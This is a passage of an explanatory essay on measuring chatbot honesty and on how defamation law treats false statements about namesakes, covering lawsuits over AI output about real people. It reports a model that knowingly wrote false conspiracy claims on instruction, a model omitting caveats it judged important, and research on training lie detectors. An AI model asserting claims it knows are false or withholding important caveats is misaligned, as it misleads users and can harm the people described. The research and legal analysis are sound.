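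On MASK, however, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The 92% in the title of the news report *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) is apparently the MASK score of one of those models. Anthropic attributes Mythos 5.1's lower honesty to instructions to promote conspiracy theories, such as the claim that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the claims were false but judged them harmless enough to write.

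Some of these answers may not have been lies. Bernard Williams, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a lie as a kind of assertion, and someone who writes a pyramid story to order may not be asserting anything. That depends on whether the eventual reader would know it was written to order. But the model's factual errors and its departures from its own beliefs clearly have different causes, and knowing more about the pyramids wouldn't have prevented the departures.

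A net score also doesn't show how often a model admits ignorance. A model that answered every question would score 0.57 if 78.5 per cent of its answers were right. A model that declined a fifth of the questions would get the same score if it answered 68.5 per cent of all the questions correctly and 11.5 per cent incorrectly. Someone with a common name would be safer with the model that declines, because it would make about half as many false claims.

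### Looking inside the model

If a probe can read from a model's internal vectors whether the model treats a sentence as true, researchers can compare that reading with the model's answer. Here too, who the name refers to doesn't matter, as long as it refers to the same person in the probed sentence and in the answer. It may refer to different people if researchers probe the bare sentence "Mara Lind has a fraud conviction" but take the answer from a long chat about a radio programme. Taking both from the same point in the same conversation would be safer. Even then, a mismatch is weak evidence of a lie unless the probe has proved reliable on similar sentences, since negated sentences and falsehoods in the prompt can cause probe errors.

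Hopkins and colleagues instead tried training models in the Gemma 3 family to report their own lies. They used about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models to train them to answer questions such as "Did you lie?" They measured how often a detector rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing would score 0.5. On the kinds of lie used in training, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 or more without it.

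The labels were also a problem, because about a quarter of them changed when another model, GPT-5, reviewed them with full information. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that some detectors learned to recognise a change of context instead of a lie. If some of the contradictions came from a change of referent, a detector would learn to classify those as lies too.

MASK covers only false statements, but a chatbot can also mislead someone by leaving something out. For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as worrying, mostly from an early version of the model, the translations sometimes showed the model treating a caveat as important and then omitting it from the answer. Omitting a caveat such as "This may be a different Mara Lind" could mislead someone in this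 way. These findings don't show how common such omissions are, and the translations could be wrong.

### Does honesty require care about truth?

Some people repeat every rumour they hear because they believe it, but it seems generous to call them honest. One could object that an honest speaker must also make some effort to check whether a claim is true, especially one that could ruin someone. On this view, a chatbot that picked up an accusation from a single page and repeated it to everyone who asked would not be honest, even if its answers matched its beliefs.

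Part of this objection is about confidence. A model that says flatly that Orwin stole from a client presents itself as fairly sure of it. If it treats the theft as only 60 per cent likely, the flat statement misrepresents what it believes. Researchers could test for this by inferring a degree of belief from the model's decisions, as Smolin and Wilder did, and comparing it with how confident the model's wording is. MASK doesn't do this, because it treats a belief as something a model either has or lacks.

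A model can be confident in a belief it formed carelessly, and the flat statement then expresses that belief accurately. In that case it seems better to call the model honest but careless. We likewise distinguish a witness who is sure of a bad memory from one who commits perjury, although an innocent defendant may go to prison in either case. The distinction also helps developers decide what to fix. If the model is careless, they need to improve its information or stop rewarding guesses, and much of the fault is theirs because they chose its training. If the model is dishonest, better information won't help, as the pyramid answers show.

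The objection is harder to answer when the model has made up the accusation. A model that gives Orwin a different career in each conversation has no settled belief for its answers to match. MASK records no lie when it finds no consistent belief, so a model that invented everything it said about obscure people could get a perfect score on questions about them. That model wouldn't be honest, because it would be presenting guesses as knowledge. A high MASK score is good evidence that a model seldom contradicts itself under pressure, but it should be reported with a measure of how often the model had a consistent belief.

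### When the model can't tell which person the user means

Suppose a chatbot has found a tribunal notice about a Dana Orwin who practised in Leeds, and a user asks about a Dana Orwin in Bristol. Three solicitors have that name, and nothing in the notice or the question rules any of them out. The chance that the notice concerns the user's solicitor is one in three. To answer honestly, the chatbot has to convey that doubt, even if it is certain that everything in the notice is true.

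The most useful answer identifies the person the information is about. The chatbot could say that a tribunal struck off a solicitor called Dana Orwin who practised in Leeds, and that it can't tell whether she is the one in Bristol. It could then suggest comparing registration numbers to find out. A general warning that information about people may be inaccurate would help much less, because the user wouldn't learn that the likely mistake is about identity. If the user can easily supply another detail, such as the name of Orwin's firm, the chatbot should ask for it before mentioning the theft.

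Sometimes the chatbot has no notice, only a weak association between the name and some wrongdoing. It should then decline to answer and avoid repeating the allegation, since "I can't confirm that she stole from a client" would raise suspicion as effectively as an accusation. It can honestly say "I don't have reliable information about her", but it shouldn't say "There is no record of any misconduct", because it hasn't checked.

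Expressing doubt can also be dishonest. If the chatbot has worked out that the woman in Leeds is someone else, it should say so or leave out the notice, rather than say that it can't tell.

Current measures of honesty give developers little reason to train for answers like these. MASK counts a noncommittal response as evasion even when the model is reporting a real doubt. Anthropic's automated audit comes closer, because it scores models on failing to mention facts that the user would clearly find important. The existence of another solicitor called Dana Orwin is such a fact. Mythos 5.1 did about as well on that score as other recent Claude models, but the score covers omissions of every kind, so confusion between people with the same name would need a separate test.

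## How does defamation law decide whom a false statement is about?

If Dana Orwin sued for defamation, the chatbot's company might reply that the accusation was true of another solicitor. Newspapers made the same argument in court long before chatbots existed, when readers took a true report about one person to be about another.

### Where reference matters in a claim

The rules differ between countries and between American states, but a defamation claim usually turns on five elements:

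- Publication: someone other than the claimant received the statement.
- Identification: the statement was about the claimant or, in the American phrase, "of and concerning" them.
- Defamatory meaning: it would lower the claimant in other people's opinion.
- Falsity: what it said about the claimant was untrue. The New Jersey Courts' model instructions for juries require the claimant to prove this, while in England the publisher has to prove that the statement was true.
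- Fault: the publisher was at least careless. American law requires this, but English law traditionally has not.

The second element concerns reference, but the others depend on it too. Deciding whether a statement is false of the claimant requires first treating it as a statement about the claimant. In *Pape v. Reither*, a Missouri appeals court therefore considered whether a statement is clear about whom it refers to as part of the initial question of whether it is defamatory.

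### The reasonable reader

American courts often rely on the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute. Under section 564, a defamatory statement is about whoever its recipient takes the speaker to have meant, as long as the recipient is right or makes a reasonable mistake. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts (1985) quoted this rule and largely followed it. Under the official comments, the statement need not name anyone, and it is enough for one recipient to connect it to the person, although the connection is less likely to be reasonable if only one recipient made it. If the connection depends on background facts, some recipient must have known them.

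Both theories of names start from the speaker, but the test in section 564 is what the recipient could reasonably conclude. The recipient can use both the descriptions and the history of the name as evidence. For example, a reader who knows that a story came from a certain court can use this to work out which defendant it describes. But a publisher can't defend itself with evidence that reasonable readers don't have, even if a philosopher would use it to determine the referent.

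The test also allows one sentence to be about two people, because two readers who know different people called Harold may each reasonably think that a story is about the Harold they know. On either theory of names, by contrast, a name used once for one person has at most one referent.

### A name meant for nobody

The House of Lords case *Hulton & Co. v. Jones* (1909, usually cited as 1910) concerned a name that a newspaper had meant as fictional. The *Sunday Chronicle* published a sketch of a French seaside resort featuring a man called "Artemus Jones". In the Court of Appeal case, *Jones v E Hulton and Co*, the setting is a motor race at Dieppe, where Jones is with a woman who is not his wife. According to a summary of *E. Hulton & Co. v. Jones*, the sketch made him a churchwarden at Peckham.

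A real Artemus Jones, a barrister, sued. He was not a churchwarden and did not live in Peckham, but he had once written signed articles for the same newspaper. His lawyers accepted that neither the writer nor the editor had known he existed. Friends testified that they had read the sketch and believed it was about him, and the jury awarded him £1,750.

In *Jones v Hulton (E.) & Company* (1909), the newspaper's barrister argued that nobody can write "of and concerning" a person without intending to, and that a writer can't know every combination of names in the directory. All four judges in the House of Lords rejected this. Lord Loreburn held that language is libellous if people who know the circumstances would reasonably think it defamatory of the claimant, whatever the writer privately intended. Lord Shaw discussed an older case in which the jury had to decide whether the claimant was "the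 person meant". He took this to be the person "meant by the words employed", not the person the writer had in mind.

The judges also approved the trial judge's instruction to the jury that the claim had to fail if sensible readers would have taken Artemus Jones for an imaginary type, like Dickens's hypocrite Mr Pecksniff. Under the same instructions, the claim could succeed if those readers would have taken him for a real person and people who knew the barrister would have thought the article was about him.

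Neither theory of names clearly implies that the sketch was about the barrister. On the causal theory, a name that a writer makes up does not refer to a stranger who happens to bear it, as in Koch's example of "Buguhajorishka". (If the writer had half remembered the name from old articles, the case would be more like that of Kripke's teacher, who uses his neighbour's name for whoever squared the circle.) On the cluster version of the description theory, the name refers to no one if nobody fits enough of the sketch. Someone who holds either theory could therefore say that the sketch was about nobody, even though the barrister kept his £1,750 in damages.

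Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton, who had dissented in the Court of Appeal, thought the rule too harsh. He pointed out that a name is only one means of identifying someone, and a fairly weak one when so many people share names. Mr Justice Morland later quoted this passage in the High Court's *O'Shea v. MGN Ltd and others* (2001). He also quoted Lord Reid, who argued in favour of the rule in 1971 that a malicious writer would often escape liability if a claim required proof of what the writer had in mind, because he could disguise a libel so that the victim's acquaintances recognised him while most readers noticed nothing.

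### Two men called Harold Newstead

The story in *Hulton* was not true of any other Artemus Jones, but in *Newstead v London Express Newspaper Ltd* (decided by the Court of Appeal in 1939 and reported in 1940), the statement was true of another man with the claimant's name. The *Daily Express* had printed a photograph of two women from a bigamy case. According to The Spectator (1939), the caption said that Harold Newstead, a 30-year-old Camberwell man, had gone to prison for nine months and "liked having two wives at once". This was true of a Camberwell barman of that name. Another Harold Newstead, also about 30, worked in his father's hairdressing business in Camberwell. He sued, saying that many of his friends thought the caption was about him.

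The jury could not agree on whether reasonable people would take the words to refer to the hairdresser, and assessed his damages at a farthing, then the smallest British coin. The appeal judges ruled that meaning the barman and telling the truth about him did not by itself give the newspaper a defence. Because the jury had not agreed, they did not rule that the newspaper had defamed the hairdresser.

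Sir Wilfred Greene, the senior judge, rejected the argument that words cannot defame B because they are true of A. He reasoned that the same words can convey different things to different groups of readers, and so can defame more than one person. He thought the risk of a coincidence should fall on whoever publishes the words, not on the innocent namesake. A newspaper can reduce this risk by describing its subject closely, while the namesake can do nothing about it.

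The caption is about the barman on both the causal theory and the cluster version, because the reporter's use of the name goes back to him through the bigamy trial and he fits every detail. The newspaper was therefore right about whom its words referred to, but the court held that this wasn't enough.

Descriptions still matter under the court's rule, as evidence for the reader. Lord Justice du Parcq explained that the jury should imagine someone who reads with reasonable care, knows that a district may contain two people of the same name, and does not ignore details that don't fit the claimant. If the caption had mentioned the bar and Crofton Road, such a reader would probably have ruled out the hairdresser. The Spectator complained that newspapers would now have to describe every Mr Jones in enough detail to exclude all the others, which it called "hard" and "unreasonable". The complaint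 seems fair for an unusual name but less so for a common one in a story about crime.

### When the facts choose the subject

In *Hanson v. Globe Newspaper Co* (1893), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court accepted the argument that later failed in *Newstead*. A Boston newspaper had reported that H. P. Hanson, a real estate and insurance broker in South Boston, paid a ten-dollar fine for evading a fare. The man in court was actually A. P. H. Hanson, another real estate and insurance broker in South Boston. H. P. Hanson sued the newspaper and lost.

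The majority treated the name as one fact among several, much as a cluster theorist would. The residence, the occupation, the court appearance and the fine all fitted A. P. H. Hanson, so the majority concluded that the article was about him and the reporter had got his initials wrong. They also assumed that such an article has only one subject. The judges wrote that if a newspaper libels one of five men called John Smith in Springfield, the other four can't recover damages just because they have the same name.

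Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, dissented, and two colleagues agreed with him. He separated the words that identify a person from the words that describe what the person did. The article identified its subject as "H. P. Hanson, a real estate and insurance broker of South Boston", which fitted the claimant. The majority could conclude that the article was about someone else only by relying on the court appearance and the fine, which were the accusation at issue. Holmes compared this to a newspaper falsely reporting that A murdered B with a knife. The newspaper could not defend itself against A by saying that its report described B's actual murderer and was true of that person.

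This has the same structure as Kripke's Gödel story, with a murder in place of a proof. A descriptivist who says that "Gödel proved the theorem" is true of Schmidt gives the answer that Holmes refused to accept from a newspaper. Holmes allowed that an accusation can help to identify its subject, but he said courts should use it for this with great caution. His reason was that most readers hadn't been in court and could tell who the prisoner was only from what the newspaper printed.

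Holmes also considered an article with two sets of identifying marks, each pointing to a different man. If some readers reasonably followed the first set and others the second, he saw nothing absurd in letting both men sue. The merged biography of Mara Lind is an article of this kind. Listeners to her programme would apply the fraud conviction to the radio host, while readers of the namesake's book would apply it to the namesake. The namesake was convicted, so only the radio host could complain that the claim about the conviction was false.

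| Statement | Causal theory | Cluster version | What readers might reasonably think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artemus Jones was at Dieppe with a woman who wasn't his wife | probably about no real person | about no one, if nobody fits enough of the sketch | about the barrister |
| Harold Newstead had two wives | about the barman | about the barman | about the barman or the hairdresser |
| H. P. Hanson paid a fine | probably about A. P. H. Hanson | about A. P. H. Hanson, if the court details count for enough | about H. P. Hanson |

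### What the publisher should have foreseen

Holmes's view prevailed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Peck v. Tribune Co* (1909), where a newspaper had mistakenly printed one person's portrait with a statement attributed to another. Holmes wrote for the court that a publisher of plainly hurtful statements is liable if they are false "or are true only of some one else". A federal appeals court later quoted this in *Memphis Commercial Appeal, Inc. v. Johnson*, a case about an article that would have been libellous of anyone except a Mrs J. C. Johnson of Savannah, Georgia.

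Under this strict liability, a publisher could lose even after taking every reasonable precaution. But in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault. The Massachusetts court had to apply this rule to the question of whom a statement was about in its 1985 case. The *Boston Globe* had criticised the "New England Tractor-Trailer School" and called its trucks unsafe. Two companies with the same president, one in Massachusetts and one in Connecticut, ran schools under roughly that name. The reporter swore that he had investigated only the Massachusetts company, but the Connecticut company sued as well.

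The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts abandoned the *Hanson* majority's emphasis on what the writer meant. It agreed with a New York court that what matters is not so much "who was aimed at, as who was hit". But a claimant must still show either that the publisher meant them and readers understood this, or that readers could reasonably take the words to be about them and the publisher was negligent in not preventing this. The court sent the Connecticut company's claim back for trial because there was evidence that the two companies presented themselves as one school and that the *Globe* knew or should have known it.

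Under this rule, the hairdresser in *Newstead* would have had to prove that his friends reasonably thought the caption was about him, and also that the newspaper should have expected such a mistake, perhaps because it knew the barman's occupation and street and left them out. Public figures face a stricter requirement called *actual malice*, which means proving that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A publisher who honestly confused two people will therefore often escape liability.

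English law has softened its rule in other ways. Since 1952, publishers who defame someone innocently have been able to limit the consequences by offering amends, which under a 1996 Act include a correction, an apology and compensation. The Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm, and UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2019) explains that this raised the earlier threshold. A claimant awarded a farthing by a jury would be unlikely to meet it.

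In *O'Shea*, the High Court dismissed a claim by a woman who closely resembled a model in an advertisement for a pornographic website. The judge, Morland, accepted that people who knew her could reasonably think she was the woman in the picture. But he reasoned that no publisher could find everyone who might look like the woman in a photograph, so strict liability would interfere too much with freedom of expression. He contrasted this with the namesakes Artemus Jones and the second Harold Newstead, whom a publisher could in theory have found. Press Gazette commented that it was hard to see why his reasoning should not cover namesakes too. The possibility of finding namesakes is one reason to treat them differently, though it is less convincing when thousands of people share a name.

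### Characters in novels

A person who claims that a novel libelled them has to argue both that a character is them and that the character does things they never did. The cluster version makes these claims hard to combine. If the false details carried enough weight, the character's name would refer to someone else or to no one, so a novelist could improve her defence by inventing more of them if courts followed this version.

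In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (California Court of Appeal, 1979), Paul Bindrim, a psychologist who ran group therapy sessions called "Nude Marathons", sued the novelist Gwen Davis Mitchell. She had attended a session after promising in writing not to write about the sessions. Her novel *Touching* describes a nude encounter group led by Dr Simon Herford, who bullies his patients in obscene language. Herford is a fat psychiatrist with long white hair, while Bindrim had short hair and was clean-shaven. But Bindrim had recorded his sessions, and the tapes closely matched parts of the book, including a conversation with a minister whose wife won't attend. Bindrim discusses the marriage politely on the tape, whereas Herford tells the minister in the crudest terms to drag her there.

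The jury found for Bindrim. The appeal court upheld the result by two votes to one and awarded $50,000 in compensation against Mitchell and her publisher, Doubleday, together, plus $25,000 in punitive damages against Doubleday. The court first asked whether a reasonable reader would understand the character to be the real Bindrim "acting as described", and then whether the book made false statements of fact.

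When the court compared Bindrim with Herford, it left aside some of the episodes that Bindrim said were libellous. It therefore did not count the obscene language as a difference between the two men, but later counted it as a false statement about Bindrim. This resembles the proposal to exclude an accusation from the cluster that determines whom the accusation is about. The court did weigh the differences in appearance and profession, and found that the similarities outweighed them.

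Presiding Justice Files dissented. He complained that Bindrim used every resemblance to prove that he was Herford and every difference to prove that the book was false. He quoted the legal scholar Harry Kalven, who had warned that lawyers could manufacture defamation endlessly in this way. A claimant argues that a statement is about him despite appearances, then easily shows that he never did what it describes, because it wasn't about him.

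But any false statement about a real person must match that person in some ways and not in others. A news story might, for example, give the right name and address but the wrong crime. Kalven's warning applies when a court counts resemblances in favour of identification but never counts differences against it. The majority avoided that mistake in principle, but it may have been too ready to find a match. Files noted that only three witnesses besides Bindrim had recognised him, that all three had taken part in or observed his sessions, and that the only feature they mentioned was the therapy, which other practitioners also used.

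Other courts have given differences more weight. The judges in *Bindrim* discussed a case in which a man lost his claim over a magazine story. The character's age and job differed from his, and he had not been in the area when the events took place. In *Stranger Than Fiction*, Goodale (1980) reported that some publishing lawyers thought *Bindrim* had endangered much of American fiction, and that Doubleday was suing Mitchell for delivering a libellous book. But in *Aguilar v. Universal City Studios, Inc* (1985), a California court applied the same test to a film character called Bertha and ruled against a real Bertha Aguilar. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that a New York judge dismissed a Harlem librarian's $100 million claim over a minor character in a Joe Klein novel because she had not met the identification requirement.

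Some legal scholars would require the words to refer unmistakably to the claimant and no one else. This rule would protect novelists, but it would also defeat the hairdresser's claim in *Newstead*, since the caption fitted the barman at least as well.

A false detail leads readers away from the claimant only if they know it is false. A colleague who had never seen Bindrim at work might recognise his methods in the novel and believe that he swore at patients. Someone who had attended his sessions would be more likely to recognise him but less likely to be deceived. The trial judge reduced the damages against Mitchell because one reader who identified Bindrim, Eleanor Hoover, already knew what had happened at the session. Readers' knowledge doesn't affect the result under the cluster version, which compares the descriptions with the facts.

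### "It was true of someone else"

Under both *Peck* and *Newstead*, if reasonable readers take a statement to be about the claimant, the publisher can't escape liability just because it is true of someone else. Its truth is judged against the facts about the claimant. If reasonable readers would not take the statement to be about the claimant, the claim fails even if the statement is true of nobody. The other person's existence is therefore not a defence in itself, though it can be useful evidence.

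If a statement is true of someone other than the claimant, that can help the publisher show that it was about the other person, when its details would lead a careful reader to them. It can also help the publisher answer a charge of negligence. A reporter who accurately copied a conviction from a court record, and had no reason to expect readers to think of someone else, may not have been careless towards a namesake. But if the reporter was researching one woman and copied another woman's record without checking, the truth of the record is no excuse, and it may even help the claimant by showing how the mistake happened.

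On these principles, a company would gain little by proving that a different solicitor took the money. The user asked about Dana Orwin and would reasonably take "She took money from a client" to be about her. If the answer added that the solicitor practised in Leeds, the user might suspect a mistake, but only if they knew that Orwin had always worked in Bristol.

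## How have courts and regulators treated false claims by AI systems about real people?

Jeffery Battle runs an aerospace business and calls himself the Aerospace Professor. In 2023 he found an AI-written summary in Microsoft's Bing search engine that described his career correctly and then, after the word "However", included the claim that Battle had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy and received an eighteen-year prison sentence. That conviction and sentence belonged to a different man, Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had tried to join the Taliban. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft for libel.

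His is the real case most like Dana Orwin's. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes it as the merging of two unrelated documents about people with similar names. By the blog's count, people had filed nine libel claims over AI output in US courts by June 2026. In most of the disputes below, the output was not true of anyone else, so a descriptivist could not excuse it as a true statement about another person.

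### Records that belonged to someone else

On the cluster version, whom "Battle" refers to in Bing's summary depends on how much weight each description gets. The business and the title fit the professor, while the guilty plea and the prison sentence fit the prisoner. If the criminal record counts for more, Microsoft could argue that it had published a true report about the prisoner. This is hard to accept because "However" signals a qualification of what came before, and a stranger's prison sentence doesn't qualify anything about the professor's career.

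No court decided whom the summary was about. In 2024 a federal judge in Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration.

A German court has ruled on a similar mixture involving companies rather than people. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a publisher's online shop and "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. The search produced an AI Overview, a summary written by Google's model, which began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious practices, including subscription traps and frequent changes of name. A second search six days later added a claim about bills based on phone calls that never took place. The publisher and its subsidiary said that the information came from reports about other, unrelated companies.

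On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court granted most of the temporary injunction the applicants had asked for (LG München I, 2026). Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order. Google had argued that the summaries didn't name the publisher and mentioned the subsidiary only in brackets. The judges answered that one of the summaries named both, so readers could recognise them. Like the English judges in Artemus Jones's case, they judged a statement's meaning by what an unprejudiced and sensible audience would understand, not by what the speaker intended.

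The first source Google's summaries cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it didn't mention the publishers. The judges treated this as a reason to conclude that the claim about the phone calls, which rested on the warning, was untrue. A descriptivist would use the same fact to argue that the claim was true of the business in the warning. But the descriptivist would have trouble finding one subject for the whole summary, since the publishers traced its details to at least two other companies.

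By the time of the hearing, Google's summaries had changed to include a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts, which an honest answer should have included from the start.

Google also argued that users could check the linked pages. The judges replied that a speaker is still responsible for a false statement that further research would disprove, just as a newspaper is responsible for a headline that makes sense without the article. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies, so the judges treated the accusation as Google's own. They reasoned that if Google weren't responsible for it, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked sites had never accused them of anything.

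The publishers lost on the statement that they worked with a certain debt collection agency. They failed to show it was false, and the judges thought it too harmless to make Google prove it true. The ruling is provisional because it came from urgent proceedings, without a full trial. The judges relied on a sworn statement and on Google's failure to offer evidence against it.

Brian Hood's complaint falls between the Munich case and an invention. In 2023 Hood, the mayor of an Australian shire, said that ChatGPT had described him as convicted in a bribery scandal that he had exposed. According to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of AI defamation disputes, his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct this, but he never sued. Several other people did admit crimes in the scandal, so the description "a man convicted in the scandal" doesn't single anyone out, and a descriptivist couldn't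 say that the accusation was true of one particular other man.

### A lawsuit that ChatGPT made up

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, brought the case that has gone furthest. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit he was writing about. ChatGPT replied that the founder of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, was suing Walters for embezzling its money, and it described Walters as the group's chief financial officer. As 報新聞 explains, Walters had never held that job, and the real complaint did not accuse him of embezzlement.

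The model introduced Walters's name without Riehl asking about him, so Riehl's question couldn't settle whom the name referred to, and the theories can differ most here. Americans who write about gun rights have long used "Mark Walters" for the radio host, so a causal theorist can say that the accusation is false of him. On the cluster version, the name refers to nobody if the model had stored the embezzlement, the finance job and little else. If the model made up those details for this one reply, the name refers to the radio host because of whatever the model had learned about him as a well-known broadcaster. A former England footballer is also called Mark Walters, but no reasonable reader would take a summary about an American gun-rights group to be about him.

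OpenAI tried three times to have the case dismissed, according to a 2025 filing in Gwinnett County Superior Court. A federal judge refused and returned the case to the state court, which also refused in January 2024. OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when there is no real dispute about the important facts. Judge Tracie Cason granted it on 19 May 2025.

She held that the reply had no defamatory meaning in context. Covington's *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that she considered what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have concluded. She wrote in her order, quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could get facts wrong. Riehl also admitted that he hadn't believed the accusation, according to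 Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

She also found no negligence. A law-firm article on Mondaq reports that OpenAI's expert described the company as leading the industry in trying to prevent such errors. Walters didn't rebut this evidence. Comparison with the industry is a weak basis for a general rule, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, for example, a US appeals court held tug owners responsible for going to sea without working radios, even though few tugs carried them. But the judge could only decide on the evidence in front of her, and Walters had to show what a more careful company would have done.

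Finally, Walters hadn't shown any harm. He testified that the reply caused him no actual damage, and Riehl never published it. By 15 November 2026, 報新聞 had found no report of an appeal.

The reasons in these accounts don't include the claim that the reply was about someone else. They also protect a company much less when a user believes the reply. The person who was about to hire Orwin had no court documents to compare with the chatbot's answer and took the work elsewhere. Cason's ruling about a sceptical journalist doesn't show that a reasonable client would have disbelieved that answer.

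The Munich judges took a different view of warnings, partly because the facts were different. By their account, the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable. They added that if everyone had to check every link, the summary would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it. This is a good objection to relying on general disclaimers, because a reader who sees "This system can make mistakes" still doesn't know which sentence is wrong.

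### Robby Starbuck's 22 complaints

Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, accused Google in *Complaint* (2025) of spreading "radioactive lies" about him for nearly two years. He had already sued Meta because its chatbot said he took part in the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. He and Meta settled in August 2025, and he agreed to advise the company on political bias and hallucination.

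The case against Google concerns 22 statements that the plaintiff says its AI products made about him between 14 August and 17 October 2025. The statements described him as a rapist, a stalker with a criminal record, and a man who had shot someone in the leg with a 9mm handgun. Some mentioned accusations by an ex-wife who does not exist. He alleges that the products also invented sources for their claims. Google has not argued that any of the statements are true.

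Descriptivism gives little reason to deny that the accusations are about Starbuck. He is well known, and Google's models had presumably stored plenty of correct information about him, so under the cluster version the name refers to him and the accusations are false of him. The ex-wife is a better example of reference failure because she does not exist, but the harmful part of a sentence about what she alleged is still about Starbuck.

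On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the defamation case *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. One element of defamation in Delaware is that the statement refers to the claimant (Adams, 2026), and Google didn't dispute that element. It argued instead that Starbuck hadn't properly alleged that anyone else had received the statements, that Google was at fault, or that he had suffered damage.

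Adams considered whether anyone had received the statements, and accepted his allegations that his children and colleagues had seen such statements and that two people had approached him about claims they had read. She distinguished *Walters* because Cason had ruled after both sides gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and believed. Nobody had yet gathered such evidence about Google's users, and the disclaimers that Google relied on weren't in evidence. She added that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a recipient believed the statement, only that a recipient would understand it as defamatory.

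Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, requires a claimant to show real harm. Adams found that distress is enough under that law, and that Starbuck had alleged it.

At this stage, a Delaware judge must assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true and ask whether he could conceivably win, so none of this means that she believed him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* points out that this test is easier to satisfy than the federal one, which requires the allegations to be plausible. Google could still win on the evidence, as OpenAI did.

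Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over a false statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court. The judge did not consider whether the overview was defamatory.

### The right man and the wrong ruling

In Sergii Grybniak's lawsuits against Google and Elon Musk's company X, there is no doubt about who is meant. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused him of raising about $600,000 from nearly 200 investors through an unregistered and fraudulent sale of crypto tokens. A federal court ruled against him for failing to register the sale but found that the fraud allegations needed a trial. He then settled without admitting or denying them and agreed to a $100,000 penalty.

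According to Grybniak, Google's AI and X's chatbot Grok both told users that a federal court had ruled that he committed fraud or deceived investors, and continued to do so after he complained. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Grok was right to attribute the accusation to the SEC but apparently wrong to attribute it to a court. Whether Grok was wrong about the court is open to some argument, because the settlement included orders under two securities law provisions that the SEC describes as antifraud rules, though Grybniak says a person can violate them through mere negligence.

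Under every theory of names, the name here refers to Grybniak. The tokens, the investors and the regulator's accusation all fit him, so the one false detail is false of him. Libel suits against newspapers often involve this kind of overstatement, and it may be the hardest kind for a user to notice, because nearly everything in the answer checks out. The claim that the companies failed to correct the output after he complained is so far only an allegation.

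### Whose knowledge counts

Whether a model sincerely believes that Starbuck is a criminal, or has any beliefs at all, does not settle whether Google is liable. Courts examine the company, and how much they examine depends on the country and the claimant.

The publishers in Munich didn't have to prove fault because they wanted an order to stop the statements rather than compensation. In the United States, a private person normally has to prove at least negligence, and a public figure has to prove actual malice, which means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters lost on this point too. He argued that OpenAI knew its chatbot could hallucinate, but he had no evidence that anyone there could have known this reply would probably be false.

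Suppose a chatbot answers ten million questions about people each day and makes a false accusation in one of every 10,000 answers. The company can be practically certain that the chatbot will make about a thousand false accusations a day. But the chance that any particular answer contains one is only 0.01 per cent, far too low to call that answer "probably false". The thousand accusations may show that the company was negligent in building or releasing the product, but they don't show that anyone knew about the one concerning Walters.

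The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* repeats law professor Eugene Volokh's 2023 argument that a specific complaint can affect whether a company is liable. If the company learns that its software regularly makes a particular false statement about someone, and doesn't take prompt and reasonable steps to stop it, a court could find that it published later copies knowingly or recklessly. Volokh also argued that Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users write, doesn't cover an accusation that a company's own program wrote.

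This makes the difference between stored and invented errors important in court. A stored error comes back when someone asks again, so a complaint gives the company fair warning. A one-off invention may never recur, and the next answer may include a different crime that nobody has complained about. Starbuck's list seems to include both kinds of error. The shooting appears once, in October. The claim that he took part in the Capitol riot appears four times in August, and Meta's chatbot had also made it. News reports about his suit against Meta may have strengthened the link between his name and the riot. If his letters to Google in July and August mentioned the riot but no shooting, he should find it easier to prove malice for the riot claim.

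Adams didn't know what those letters contained, but she allowed the claim to continue because they might have described the same 22 statements and reached the people who could have stopped the statements. Starbuck will eventually have to prove that the individuals responsible for the publication had the knowledge, which courts call bringing it "home" to them. A company can't have actual malice merely because one employee knew a fact and another published the opposite. Google argued that its legal department doesn't control its models, but Adams noted that many people manage such products together and declined to decide so early who was responsible.

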